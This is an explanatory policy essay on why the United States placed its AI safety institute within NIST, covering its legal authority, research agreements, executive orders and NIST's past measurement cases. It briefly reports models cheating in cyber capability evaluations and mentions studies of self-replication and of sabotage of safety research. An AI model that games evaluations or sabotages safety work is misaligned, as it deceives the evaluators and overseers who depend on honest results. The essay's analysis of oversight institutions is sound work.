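# Why governments housed AI safety institutes in standards and measurement agencies

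## AI safety institutes and measurement agencies explained

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in late 2023. Such an institute needs a host ministry, agency or research body. The United States chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST is the clear example of a measurement agency as host. Most other governments chose a ministry, a research institute or an IT agency, so the question of why governments put these institutes in measurement agencies is mostly about the United States.

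### What a safety institute does

The institutes' first task is testing. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and try to examine them before release, while the developer can still make changes. This is usually called pre-deployment testing. In November 2024 the British institute, AISI (the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given both institutes access before the public release. No law required Anthropic to do this. It had signed a research and testing agreement, which the US institute announced in August 2024 along with a similar one with OpenAI, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

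In such a test, evaluators set the model tasks and score what it does. In May 2024, AISI listed its test subjects as cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, the ability to act as an agent (to carry out a string of steps unaided), and how well a model's safeguards hold. The quickest method is to give the model hundreds of questions and have a program mark the answers. Other tasks are closer to real work. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and in longer simulations it must complete a whole attack. The result is normally a comparison. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, for example, it reported that this was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Such a result helps a government judge how capable the technology is, but it doesn't determine whether OpenAI may sell the model.

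Institutes also advise other parts of government and work with their foreign counterparts. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. NIST announced that the US institute had signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation of AI that agencies may buy. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. A wider group meets as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

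### What a measurement agency does

A measurement agency exists so that two people who measure the same thing in different places get the same answer. NIST calibrates instruments, keeps official time and sells reference materials, which are samples whose composition is known precisely enough for laboratories to check their equipment against them. It also works on test methods, the written procedures that specify how many samples to take, under what conditions, and how to report the uncertainty. Finally, it supports voluntary standards, which are agreed technical specifications that bind no one until a law, contract or purchaser requires them. Committees of companies, engineers and officials write most voluntary standards in the United States, and NIST provides them with staff, data and methods.

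The agency's legal powers match this work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gives a high-level list of them in its profile *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*: NIST may collect and publish reference data, ask manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards, sign cooperative research agreements and do research on computer security. Nothing on the list would let NIST fine a company, demand its records or stop a sale.

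AI is hard for this kind of agency to measure because nobody has a reference sample of "ability to help with a cyberattack". Scores also depend on the test set-up. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which produces scores that don't reflect the skill being tested. NIST treats these as measurement problems in a fairly traditional sense. It has argued that evaluators get more valid statistics when they state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. A newer draft guide, which accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. The draft is open for public comment until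 22 February 2027.

### Four jobs at the petrol pump

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate measuring, setting standards, certifying and enforcing. Different people can do these four jobs, as they do for petrol pumps in the United States.

Making sure a fuel pump delivers the five gallons a driver pays for takes measurement, standard-setting, certification and enforcement. NIST and the state laboratories handle measurement. NIST maintains the reference for volume, and the laboratories check inspectors' metal test cans against standards that trace back to it. The National Conference on Weights and Measures, an association made up mainly of state and local officials, with industry taking part, sets the standard. Its members vote on how accurate a pump must be, and NIST gives technical advice and publishes the text as a handbook. The handbook allows a pump already in use to be off by about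 half a per cent, but this limit is legally binding only where a state has adopted the handbook into law. For certification, evaluators test a sample of a new design against the handbook before the manufacturer sells it, and the Conference issues a certificate. State and county inspectors enforce the standard by drawing five gallons from a pump into a test can, and they can take the pump out of service if it delivers too little.

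So NIST does the first job, helps with the second, and plays no part in shutting down a pump. It comes closer to certification in its programme for accrediting testing laboratories, but there it vouches for the laboratory's competence, and the laboratory evaluates the product.

For frontier models in the United States, NIST does the first two jobs. Its institute measures the models, and its staff help industry write voluntary standards. The other jobs barely exist at federal level. The institute's published remit, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for evaluations and voluntary agreements, but not for safety certificates or the power to hold back a release. Officials have blurred the line between measuring and certifying. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard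 Lutnick, in 2025, describing a place to go with the question "Is this a safe model?" and adding "we're not going to regulate it". Answering that question would take a certifier, but the body Lutnick had in mind could only report how a model scored.

A test can also gain force through government purchasing. If the General Services Administration wrote a test into its purchasing terms, a company that wanted federal business would have to take it, much as a pump maker has to satisfy the handbook once a state has adopted it. The government would then enforce the test as a buyer.

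### Three names and one host

The US institute has had three names and has always been part of NIST. Joe Biden's administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The Department of Commerce (2023) said it would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", and its tasks included developing standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. In early June 2025, under Donald Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, noted that it would stay within NIST, which NIST (2025) confirmed. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

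The last change follows from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST changed its AI topic page the next day. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still has its original publication date, nine years before the term became official. The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

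In federal documents, "superintelligence" has a much broader meaning than the usual one of a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition would include a spam filter. Giella also found departments still using both "AI" and "superintelligence" in December.

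The 2025 change was more substantial than the 2026 one. In 2023 the institute's stated purpose was safety and trust. From 2025 it was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for work on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". CAISSI's remit repeats that last phrase with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Three claims about the host

NIST has a measurement mandate, meaning the law tasks it with developing tests, methods and voluntary standards but gives it no power to make anyone follow them. Such a mandate might limit a safety institute's enforcement, independence, or attention to catastrophic risk, but shortcomings in these areas could also have causes other than the host agency.

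Missing legislation may instead explain why access to models is voluntary, since a president cannot give an agency a power that Congress has not granted. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order on AI and cybersecurity Trump signed in June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The text of the order, the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), assigns work on the secure deployment of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others. None of these is a measurement agency, yet access is still voluntary.

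Money is another factor. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2025 federal budget request sought an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing, including the institute. An institute with few staff and little computing power will test few models, whichever agency houses it. The government of the day also matters. Lutnick's remark about not regulating was a statement of policy, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the vice president again praised working with AI companies over regulating them. An administration with that view would probably have wanted a voluntary institute in any department.

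The US institute has had the same host agency since 2023, while the president and the institute's remit and name have changed. The host therefore cannot by itself explain what changed between 2024 and 2026. It is harder to explain what stayed constant, because the US also lacked a federal licensing law throughout. Only a comparison with other countries can help separate the effect of the host from the effect of having no such law.

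**Enforcement power** is legal authority to demand information, impose conditions, fine, or block a release. The claim would be stronger if lawmakers had been ready to grant this authority but held back because NIST is not a regulator. It would be weaker if institutes in ministries turned out to be equally powerless. An early sign of this is that AISI, which sits in a ministry, calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced new partners, and Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Such wide access would not settle the matter, because enforcement concerns what happens when a developer refuses a test or ignores a bad result.

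An institute is independent if it can choose its tests, reach findings and publish them without direction from politicians or the companies it tests. Housing it in a measurement agency might protect its independence, because the agency's reputation rests on neutral technical work. It might also weaken it, because an agency that cannot compel access depends on companies' cooperation. An instruction to drop a test or a company's veto over publication would be evidence of weak independence, and a published finding that embarrassed the government or a developer would be evidence of strong independence. It is harder to link either kind of evidence to the institute's placement in NIST. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. That shows political influence over the terms of testing, but it is evidence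 against using a measurement agency as host only if another host in the same executive branch would have resisted.

**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of mass harm, for example through an AI-aided biological attack, a large-scale cyberattack or loss of human control over AI systems. The worry is that measurement specialists will favour dangers they already know how to measure. CAISI's remit lends this some support, since its staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three could involve mass harm, but loss of control is not among the examples. AISI, by contrast, has published a benchmark for whether models can replicate themselves and a study of whether they would sabotage safety research. This difference could come from CAISI's place in a measurement agency, but it could equally come from a difference between the two governments,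 because the Trump administration set CAISI's remit. The case for blaming the host agency would be stronger if the same gap appeared under Biden or in measurement agencies abroad. NIST publications on loss of control would weaken that case, and NIST has recently at least come close to the subject with a post on agents that cheat in evaluations and a guide to preparing for incidents while a model is still in training or under test.

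## Laws and official statements: why the United States chose NIST

The United States set up its institute without passing a law. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the institute. On 2 November NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a research consortium attached to it. At the end of the invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST cited three sets of provisions as its legal authority for the project, all older than the order: its founding statute, the AI mandate that Congress gave it in 2020, and the general law on cooperative research agreements. It mentioned the order only as a source of tasks and priorities.

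### What NIST could already do

Congress founded NIST in March 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and has amended its statute many times since. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), includes among the agency's functions developing ways to test "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems" and research on test methods for computers. A language model is a system, and a closing clause lets the director add similar activities. NIST's power to certify is much narrower. It covers measurement standards, measuring instruments and reference materials, but the statute gives NIST no general power to certify commercial products.

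In 2014, Congress gave NIST the job of supporting voluntary, industry-led standards for cyber risks to critical infrastructure. It barred NIST from requiring any particular product or design in that work, and barred every federal, state and local agency from using what companies share with NIST for this purpose to regulate them. This part of the statute reflects an expectation that companies would give NIST information if doing so could not hurt them. The protection covers only the cyber-risk work, so an AI developer that hands over a model for testing cannot rely on it.

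The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added AI to NIST's mandate. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to NIST. The law requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It also allows NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including how they withstand attack, and on audits and benchmarks for "safety assurance". The Act gave NIST two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. An amendment of August 2022 let NIST set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for finding out how AI systems fail or are vulnerable to attack. These clauses cover almost all the testing that the institute later did, but none of them obliges a developer to take part.

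NIST had already used the mandate when Biden signed the order. A timeline in NIST slides (2024) lists the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, an online resource centre in March and a public working group on generative AI in June. So the agency could build on an existing framework, staff and industry contacts, as well as its much longer record in other technologies.

Funding was a weaker part of the case for NIST. The Act authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising by a tenth each year to $93.7 million in 2025. But an agency can't spend authorised money until Congress passes a separate appropriation, and the institute had no appropriation of its own when it was announced. In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million to establish it, whereas Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its institute. The US institute could open quickly partly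 because NIST already existed and partly because it started small.

### How a cooperative research agreement works

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to help industry use government laboratories. Under the U.S. Code, both sides may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The law does not treat a CRADA as a procurement contract, so NIST can study a model without buying access to it.

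NIST can arrange to study a developer's new model without a vote in Congress or a new regulation. The two sides first define research that fits NIST's mission, which Congress had already extended to cover AI. They then write down what each will supply. The company might provide access to the model, and NIST the evaluators and test sets. They also settle who owns any inventions. The company keeps those its own employees make, normally giving the government a free licence in return, and it can choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to those that NIST staff help to make. The head of the agency may reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes, and must give written reasons for doing either.

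Confidentiality gives the developer a reason to sign. NIST may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from a partner. It may also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years, even from Freedom of Information Act requests, if they would have been trade secrets had the company supplied them. These protections fit poorly with how the agency presented the project. In workshop remarks that NIST (2023) published that November, the speaker told participants that the solution to AI safety could not be secret, because open knowledge creates trust. An agreement can serve both confidentiality and openness if it covers test methods, but this is harder when the joint work finds a dangerous weakness in a particular product.

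The law also allows a laboratory to take a partner's money and use it to hire people for the joint project, outside the agency's normal staffing limits. This is a real hazard to the independence of an institute that has $10 million and wants to test its partner's products, although the permission doesn't show that the institute took any money. In its consortium notice, NIST asked for expertise, data, models, facilities and infrastructure.

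NIST opened the consortium to any organisation with something to contribute and accepted members on a first-come, first-served basis. By July 2024 the consortium had 280 members. The testing agreements that individual developers signed from August 2024 were also voluntary.

This legal footing survived a change of president and the end of the original order. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it again told applicants that they would sign a CRADA (NIST, 2026).

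### How the executive order divided the work

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST tasks but did not create an institute. It split the work on advanced models among several officials according to what each could already do.

NIST was assigned the guidelines and had 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, extend its guidance on secure software, and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write procedures for red-teaming, a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it as an adversary would. NIST met the deadline. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described the results in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and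 International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They included a draft guide for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models.

The Energy Secretary had the same 270 days to plan tools for judging whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it was the obvious choice for the nuclear part. The two agencies' assignments overlapped somewhat, since biological risk appeared on both NIST's list and Energy's.

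The job of compelling companies went to the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights, and how the model did in red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information.

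Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Kelly said most models then on the market had used around 10^25 operations, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

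The compulsory and voluntary parts were connected. Once NIST had issued its red-teaming guidance, companies would have to report how their models performed in tests that followed it. NIST would therefore shape what the government could require without imposing any requirements itself. Similarly, the Homeland Security Secretary had to work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure operators, and White House officials then had to coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. In remarks published that week, the U.S. Department of Commerce called voluntary measures "coupled with reporting requirements" an important step towards safe development.

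A different part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handled the reports. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, said he would have expected her institute to be in charge of them. Kelly answered that the bureau held the regulatory role under the Defense Production Act. The administration did not have to choose between a measurement agency and legal compulsion, and it housed both in one department. But the order allowed it to compel only information. It did not require licences or allow the government to block a release.

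The reporting rules were still unfinished when Kelly spoke in July 2024. The bureau proposed a regulation that September but had not made it final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now marks the order as defunct. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports and NIST's list of tasks. It left the 1901 statute, the 2020 Act and the CRADA law in place, so only the voluntary part of the arrangement survived. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo, whichever agency housed the institute.

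### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden divided the testing more precisely in a national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing of their models before and after release. The institute was to lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction. It had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

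Classified work went to other agencies. The National Security Agency was to develop the capacity for rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities. The Energy Department took the lead on nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had to draw up a joint plan for classified tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer.

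NIST was meant to be the government's point of contact and to run the tests that need no security clearance, not to measure every danger by itself. This weakens the complaint that a measurement agency lacks the secret knowledge needed to judge weapons risks, since under the memorandum, NIST relied on other agencies for that knowledge.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials cited NIST's scientific record more than anything else. When the Department of Commerce announced the institute, Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to build on "NIST's long history of developing standards". The consortium notice cited the agency's long record of work with government and business. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also pointed to NIST's track record in the department's February 2024 release naming Kelly as director, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Prabhakar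 had run NIST in the 1990s, so she knew the agency well but was hardly a neutral judge of it.

Kelly gave a fuller explanation at CSIS, when Allen asked why one body should do testing, guidance and basic research, which government usually keeps apart. She replied that nobody yet understood the models well enough to separate the three tasks. Researchers had to find out what a good test was, evaluators had to try it, and the guidance had to change with the results. NIST already worked this way and had the scientists for it, which she called part of the reason "why we're at NIST". The institute's strategy document of May 2024 was based on the same idea, that AI safety depends on science.

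The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president, endorsed the choice in December 2023. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the institute "especially well positioned" because of NIST's global reputation for standards. The committee also described NIST as a "neutral, independent federal agency". NIST does have a reputation for neutrality, but it is not legally independent. It belongs to a department under a political appointee, and its statute gives its functions to the Commerce Secretary "acting through" the director, so any independence it has comes from custom. The committee was more worried about money. It wanted secure funding for full-time researchers and computing power, and warned against leaving sensitive work to consortium volunteers.

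The other stated advantage was industry's trust in NIST. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency that "prides itself on the strong partnerships" it has built, and credits its open processes for the wide use of its guidance. Kelly argued that companies had their own reasons to cooperate, because a serious accident would hold back innovation. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, applauded the institute's strategy and expected it to be the "cornerstone" of American work on AI safety. He mentioned that the institute was part of NIST but did not argue that another host would have been worse.

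Kelly also said that the institute was not a regulator because it had to be nimble, given how new frontier models were and how fast they changed. That may be a good argument for the design, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since only Congress could have made NIST a regulator.

### The alternatives of 2023

The most ambitious alternative was a new agency that would license frontier models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included an independent oversight body to license advanced general-purpose models and audit their makers. Opponents feared that licensing would protect large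 companies from smaller rivals. At Altman's hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Congress would have had to create a licensing agency by statute, define which models it covered, set penalties, and fund it. It passed no such law. Washington Technology reported that Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity explicitly rules out licensing and preclearance.

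The Energy Department was a much more practical candidate, at least for testing. It had supercomputers, cleared staff and secure buildings, and a Senate committee held a hearing on its role in AI in September 2023. It could also sign CRADAs, because the U.S. Code lets federal laboratories do so, although those that contractors run for the department need an extra round of approval. Energy would have needed money from Congress, as NIST did, but no new power for a voluntary programme. The CRADA law therefore explains how the institute could start without legislation, but not why it started at NIST. Unlike Energy, NIST had an explicit mandate for AI standards and a reputation untouched by nuclear weapons. The mandate is on record, but it is only a guess that the reputation mattered to anyone in the White House.

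Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency worked with the owners of power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. The department too could have run voluntary tests under existing law, but it would have needed a new statute to inspect models against a developer's wishes or to delay a release. Biden instead gave it an advisory role, with a board of outside experts on AI safety and security, alongside the work on infrastructure guidelines.

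The Federal Trade Commission stood out because it already had enforcement powers. It can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices and order them to produce information, and in July 2023 news broke that it was investigating OpenAI. It could have acted immediately against a company that lied about its safety tests. But it had no mandate to test frontier models before release and no power to license them, and both would have taken an act of Congress. The commission is also an independent regulator, and the Federal Register text of the order excludes such regulators from its definition of "agency". The order encourages them to act but does not instruct them, so Biden could not give the commission a deadline as he could NIST.

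### What the documents prove about motive

Congress gave NIST the AI standards job in 2020. Biden's executive order gave it matching tasks in October 2023, and the Commerce Department then announced an institute to support them. Kelly confirmed this sequence in Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, where she named the tasks the order had assigned to NIST as her first priority. NIST was therefore already responsible for most of the institute's work when the institute was announced. Putting the institute elsewhere would have meant moving that work or duplicating it.

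Scientific reputation and good relations with industry are also documented reasons, but only in that officials publicly cited them. That speed was a reason is mostly an inference, though a strong one. The consortium notice appeared three days after the order and relied only on existing law. The timing also suited diplomacy. Britain was hosting the first AI Safety Summit that week, and the U.S. Department of Commerce, in its remarks there, welcomed the British institute and announced the American one in the same sentence. None of this shows that an official rejected a slower option because it was slow.

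The inference that NIST was chosen for its support from both parties is weaker still. The 2020 Act passed with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but members were voting on an entire defence bill. The policy analyst Dean Ball said in an interview after the 2024 election that NIST has fans among Republicans and Democrats. That helps to explain why NIST remained the host after a change of president. It is not evidence of what Biden's staff were thinking a year earlier, and the official statements of 2023 do not mention bipartisan support.

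There is no public record that the administration formally compared NIST with other hosts. The order, the department's announcements and the consortium notice contain no such comparison. Kelly gave the closest thing to an insider's account. She had worked on the order at the White House and called herself one of the driving forces behind it. But she gave her account nine months later, as head of the institute, and nobody asked her which other agencies the White House had considered. The advisory committee's endorsement came after the decision, so it cannot have been a cause.

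Announcements are poor evidence of motive. Officials would have praised NIST's science in November 2023 whether they chose it for that science, because companies would not object, or because no other agency could start that week. Drafts of the order or a memo on possible hosts, if they exist, could help show which explanation is right. The Presidential Records Act generally keeps White House files closed to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, or until January 2030 in Biden's case. A president can restrict confidential advice for up to twelve years.

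## Historical cases: how NIST's measurements were used and contested

The officials who praised NIST's record in 2023 said little about what was in it. The record includes voluntary documents that later became compulsory, a law that lets NIST demand evidence, and two serious failures of independence, one in 1953 and one that came to light in 2013. This history shows what an agency with NIST's powers has been able to achieve and how others have put pressure on it, but it can't show why Biden's staff chose NIST.

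### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama told NIST to write a common guide to cyber risk for companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST held workshops with industry and published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The document sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lists the results an organisation should aim for under each. The framework was voluntary, and companies could adopt only parts of it.

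On 11 May 2017, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to plan the security of their own operations around the framework (Savage, 2017, *White House Releases Cybersecurity Executive Order*). MeriTalk quoted the president's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, as saying departments would now "practice what we preach". The framework remained voluntary for companies, as it had been since 2014, but agency heads had to follow it because they take orders from the president.

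Each agency had 90 days to report on its risk management to the Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office. HSToday reported that those two bodies would judge whether the agency's protections were adequate. NIST did not police agencies' use of the framework. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order required only one of its reports to go to Congress or the public. The budget office did publish overall figures in May 2018. A year after the order had made agencies use the framework, it rated the cybersecurity programmes of 71 out of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk.

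### Encryption standards

Congress wrote into law a permanent process for making NIST's encryption standards binding. NIST develops a Federal Information Processing Standard, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, and sends it to the Commerce Secretary with advice on how far to make it binding. According to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*, the Secretary has six months to decide and must make minimum security requirements "compulsory and binding". The president may reject or change a standard but cannot delegate that decision, and notice of it must appear promptly in the Federal Register.

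The rules also cover systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, and NIST's *Compliance FAQs* adds state agencies that administer federal programmes such as Medicaid. National security systems are exempt. The Secretary could waive a standard that would harm an agency's mission or cost the system's operator too much, until Congress abolished the waivers in 2002.

Encryption is also where NIST comes closest to certifying commercial products. According to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST set up a validation programme for encryption hardware and software in 1995. Accredited private laboratories test products against the standard, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificates. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data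 need validated products, so NIST can keep a product out of much of the federal market by withholding a certificate, although the maker can still sell it to other buyers. A measurement agency can therefore act as a gatekeeper if a law requires its certificates.

### Building collapses

After the World Trade Center fell in September 2001, the engineers who first studied the collapse struggled to get the building plans, and much of the steel was scrapped before they could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send a team to a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team may enter the site, inspect records, and remove and test parts of the structure. NIST's director can subpoena documents and witnesses.

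These powers end with the investigation. The team must publish a report and recommend improvements to building codes, but NIST cannot order an owner to change a building, and nobody may use the report in a lawsuit for damages. In 2005 NIST published its findings on the twin towers with 30 recommendations. The International Code Council accepted more than twenty code changes based on them for the 2009 edition of its model codes, including an extra stairway in buildings over 420 feet tall. The council is a private association in which public officials have the final vote. Its changes bound builders only where a state or city had adopted the new edition into law, as with the handbook for petrol pumps.

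The Act is strong evidence that a measurement agency can have legal power over the people it studies. Congress gave NIST the power to compel evidence because voluntary cooperation had failed, but did not make it a regulator. However, Congress acted only after a catastrophe, and the power applies only after a building has failed. Testing AI before deployment would need a power that applies before anything has gone wrong.

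### Face recognition

In 2019 NIST examined whether face-recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, covered 189 products from 99 developers, who had volunteered their software for a long-running NIST test programme. NIST ran the software on its own computers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

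The software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or miss a match between two photographs of the same person (a false negative). According to the report's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reprinted, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. With the good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for eastern European faces.

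NIST also tested searches of one photograph against a whole collection, using 1.6 million FBI mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reported that NIST found more false positives for African American women in those searches. Some products avoided the problem, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, read the same data more favourably. It pointed out that only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group. This is compatible with NIST's ratios. If a product wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another, the second rate is a hundred times higher but still only 0.1 per cent. How much that matters depends on the use. A border officer comparing a traveller with one passport photograph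 will rarely see a false match at such rates. But in a search of 1.6 million mugshots, even one error per million comparisons would produce one or two wrong suspects on average.

The study had no legal force. Customs and Border Protection defended its use of face recognition at airports and listed the steps it had taken to make the technology reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. Congress did not pass a law on the subject, but Virginia did in 2022. Police there may use only face-recognition software that NIST has evaluated and that achieved at least 98 per cent true positives in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Developers that want to sell to police in Virginia must therefore take a test that NIST still describes as voluntary.

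### How a voluntary measurement becomes binding

In all these cases, NIST produced a text or a measurement, and someone with authority over a particular group then required that group to use it. The president did this for federal agencies, the Commerce Secretary for federal computer systems, states and cities for builders, and Virginia's legislature for its police. Each requirement applied only to those under that authority, so the Cybersecurity Framework could be compulsory for the Treasury but optional for a bank.

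A NIST document has to be precise enough for a rule to cite. Virginia could write "98 per cent" into law because NIST already reported a comparable number for every product. Somebody also has to check compliance. In these cases another body usually did so, with encryption the main exception. Turning NIST's work into rules also takes time. The framework was three years old when it became compulsory for agencies, Virginia's law came more than two years after the face-recognition study, and nearly eight years passed between the fall of the towers and the new building codes.

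These cases suggest that AI testing remains voluntary mainly because no other federal body with authority over AI developers has made NIST's tests a condition of release. NIST's lack of enforcement power is a poor explanation, since all of these measurements acquired legal force despite it. Federal purchasing terms could bind only developers that want government contracts, so binding every developer would take a law from Congress or a state legislature.

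The arrangement also exposes the people who make the measurements, because any company that loses when a government acts on a measurement has a reason to attack them.

### The battery additive of 1953

The worst such attack came in 1953, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said revived worn-out car batteries. The historian Martin (2025) recounts that the bureau had tested battery additives since the 1920s and considered them worthless. AD-X2 was mainly magnesium sulphate and sodium sulphate, the usual ingredients of such additives. The bureau had no power over its sale, but it tested products for the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which could cut off a fraudulent company's mail.

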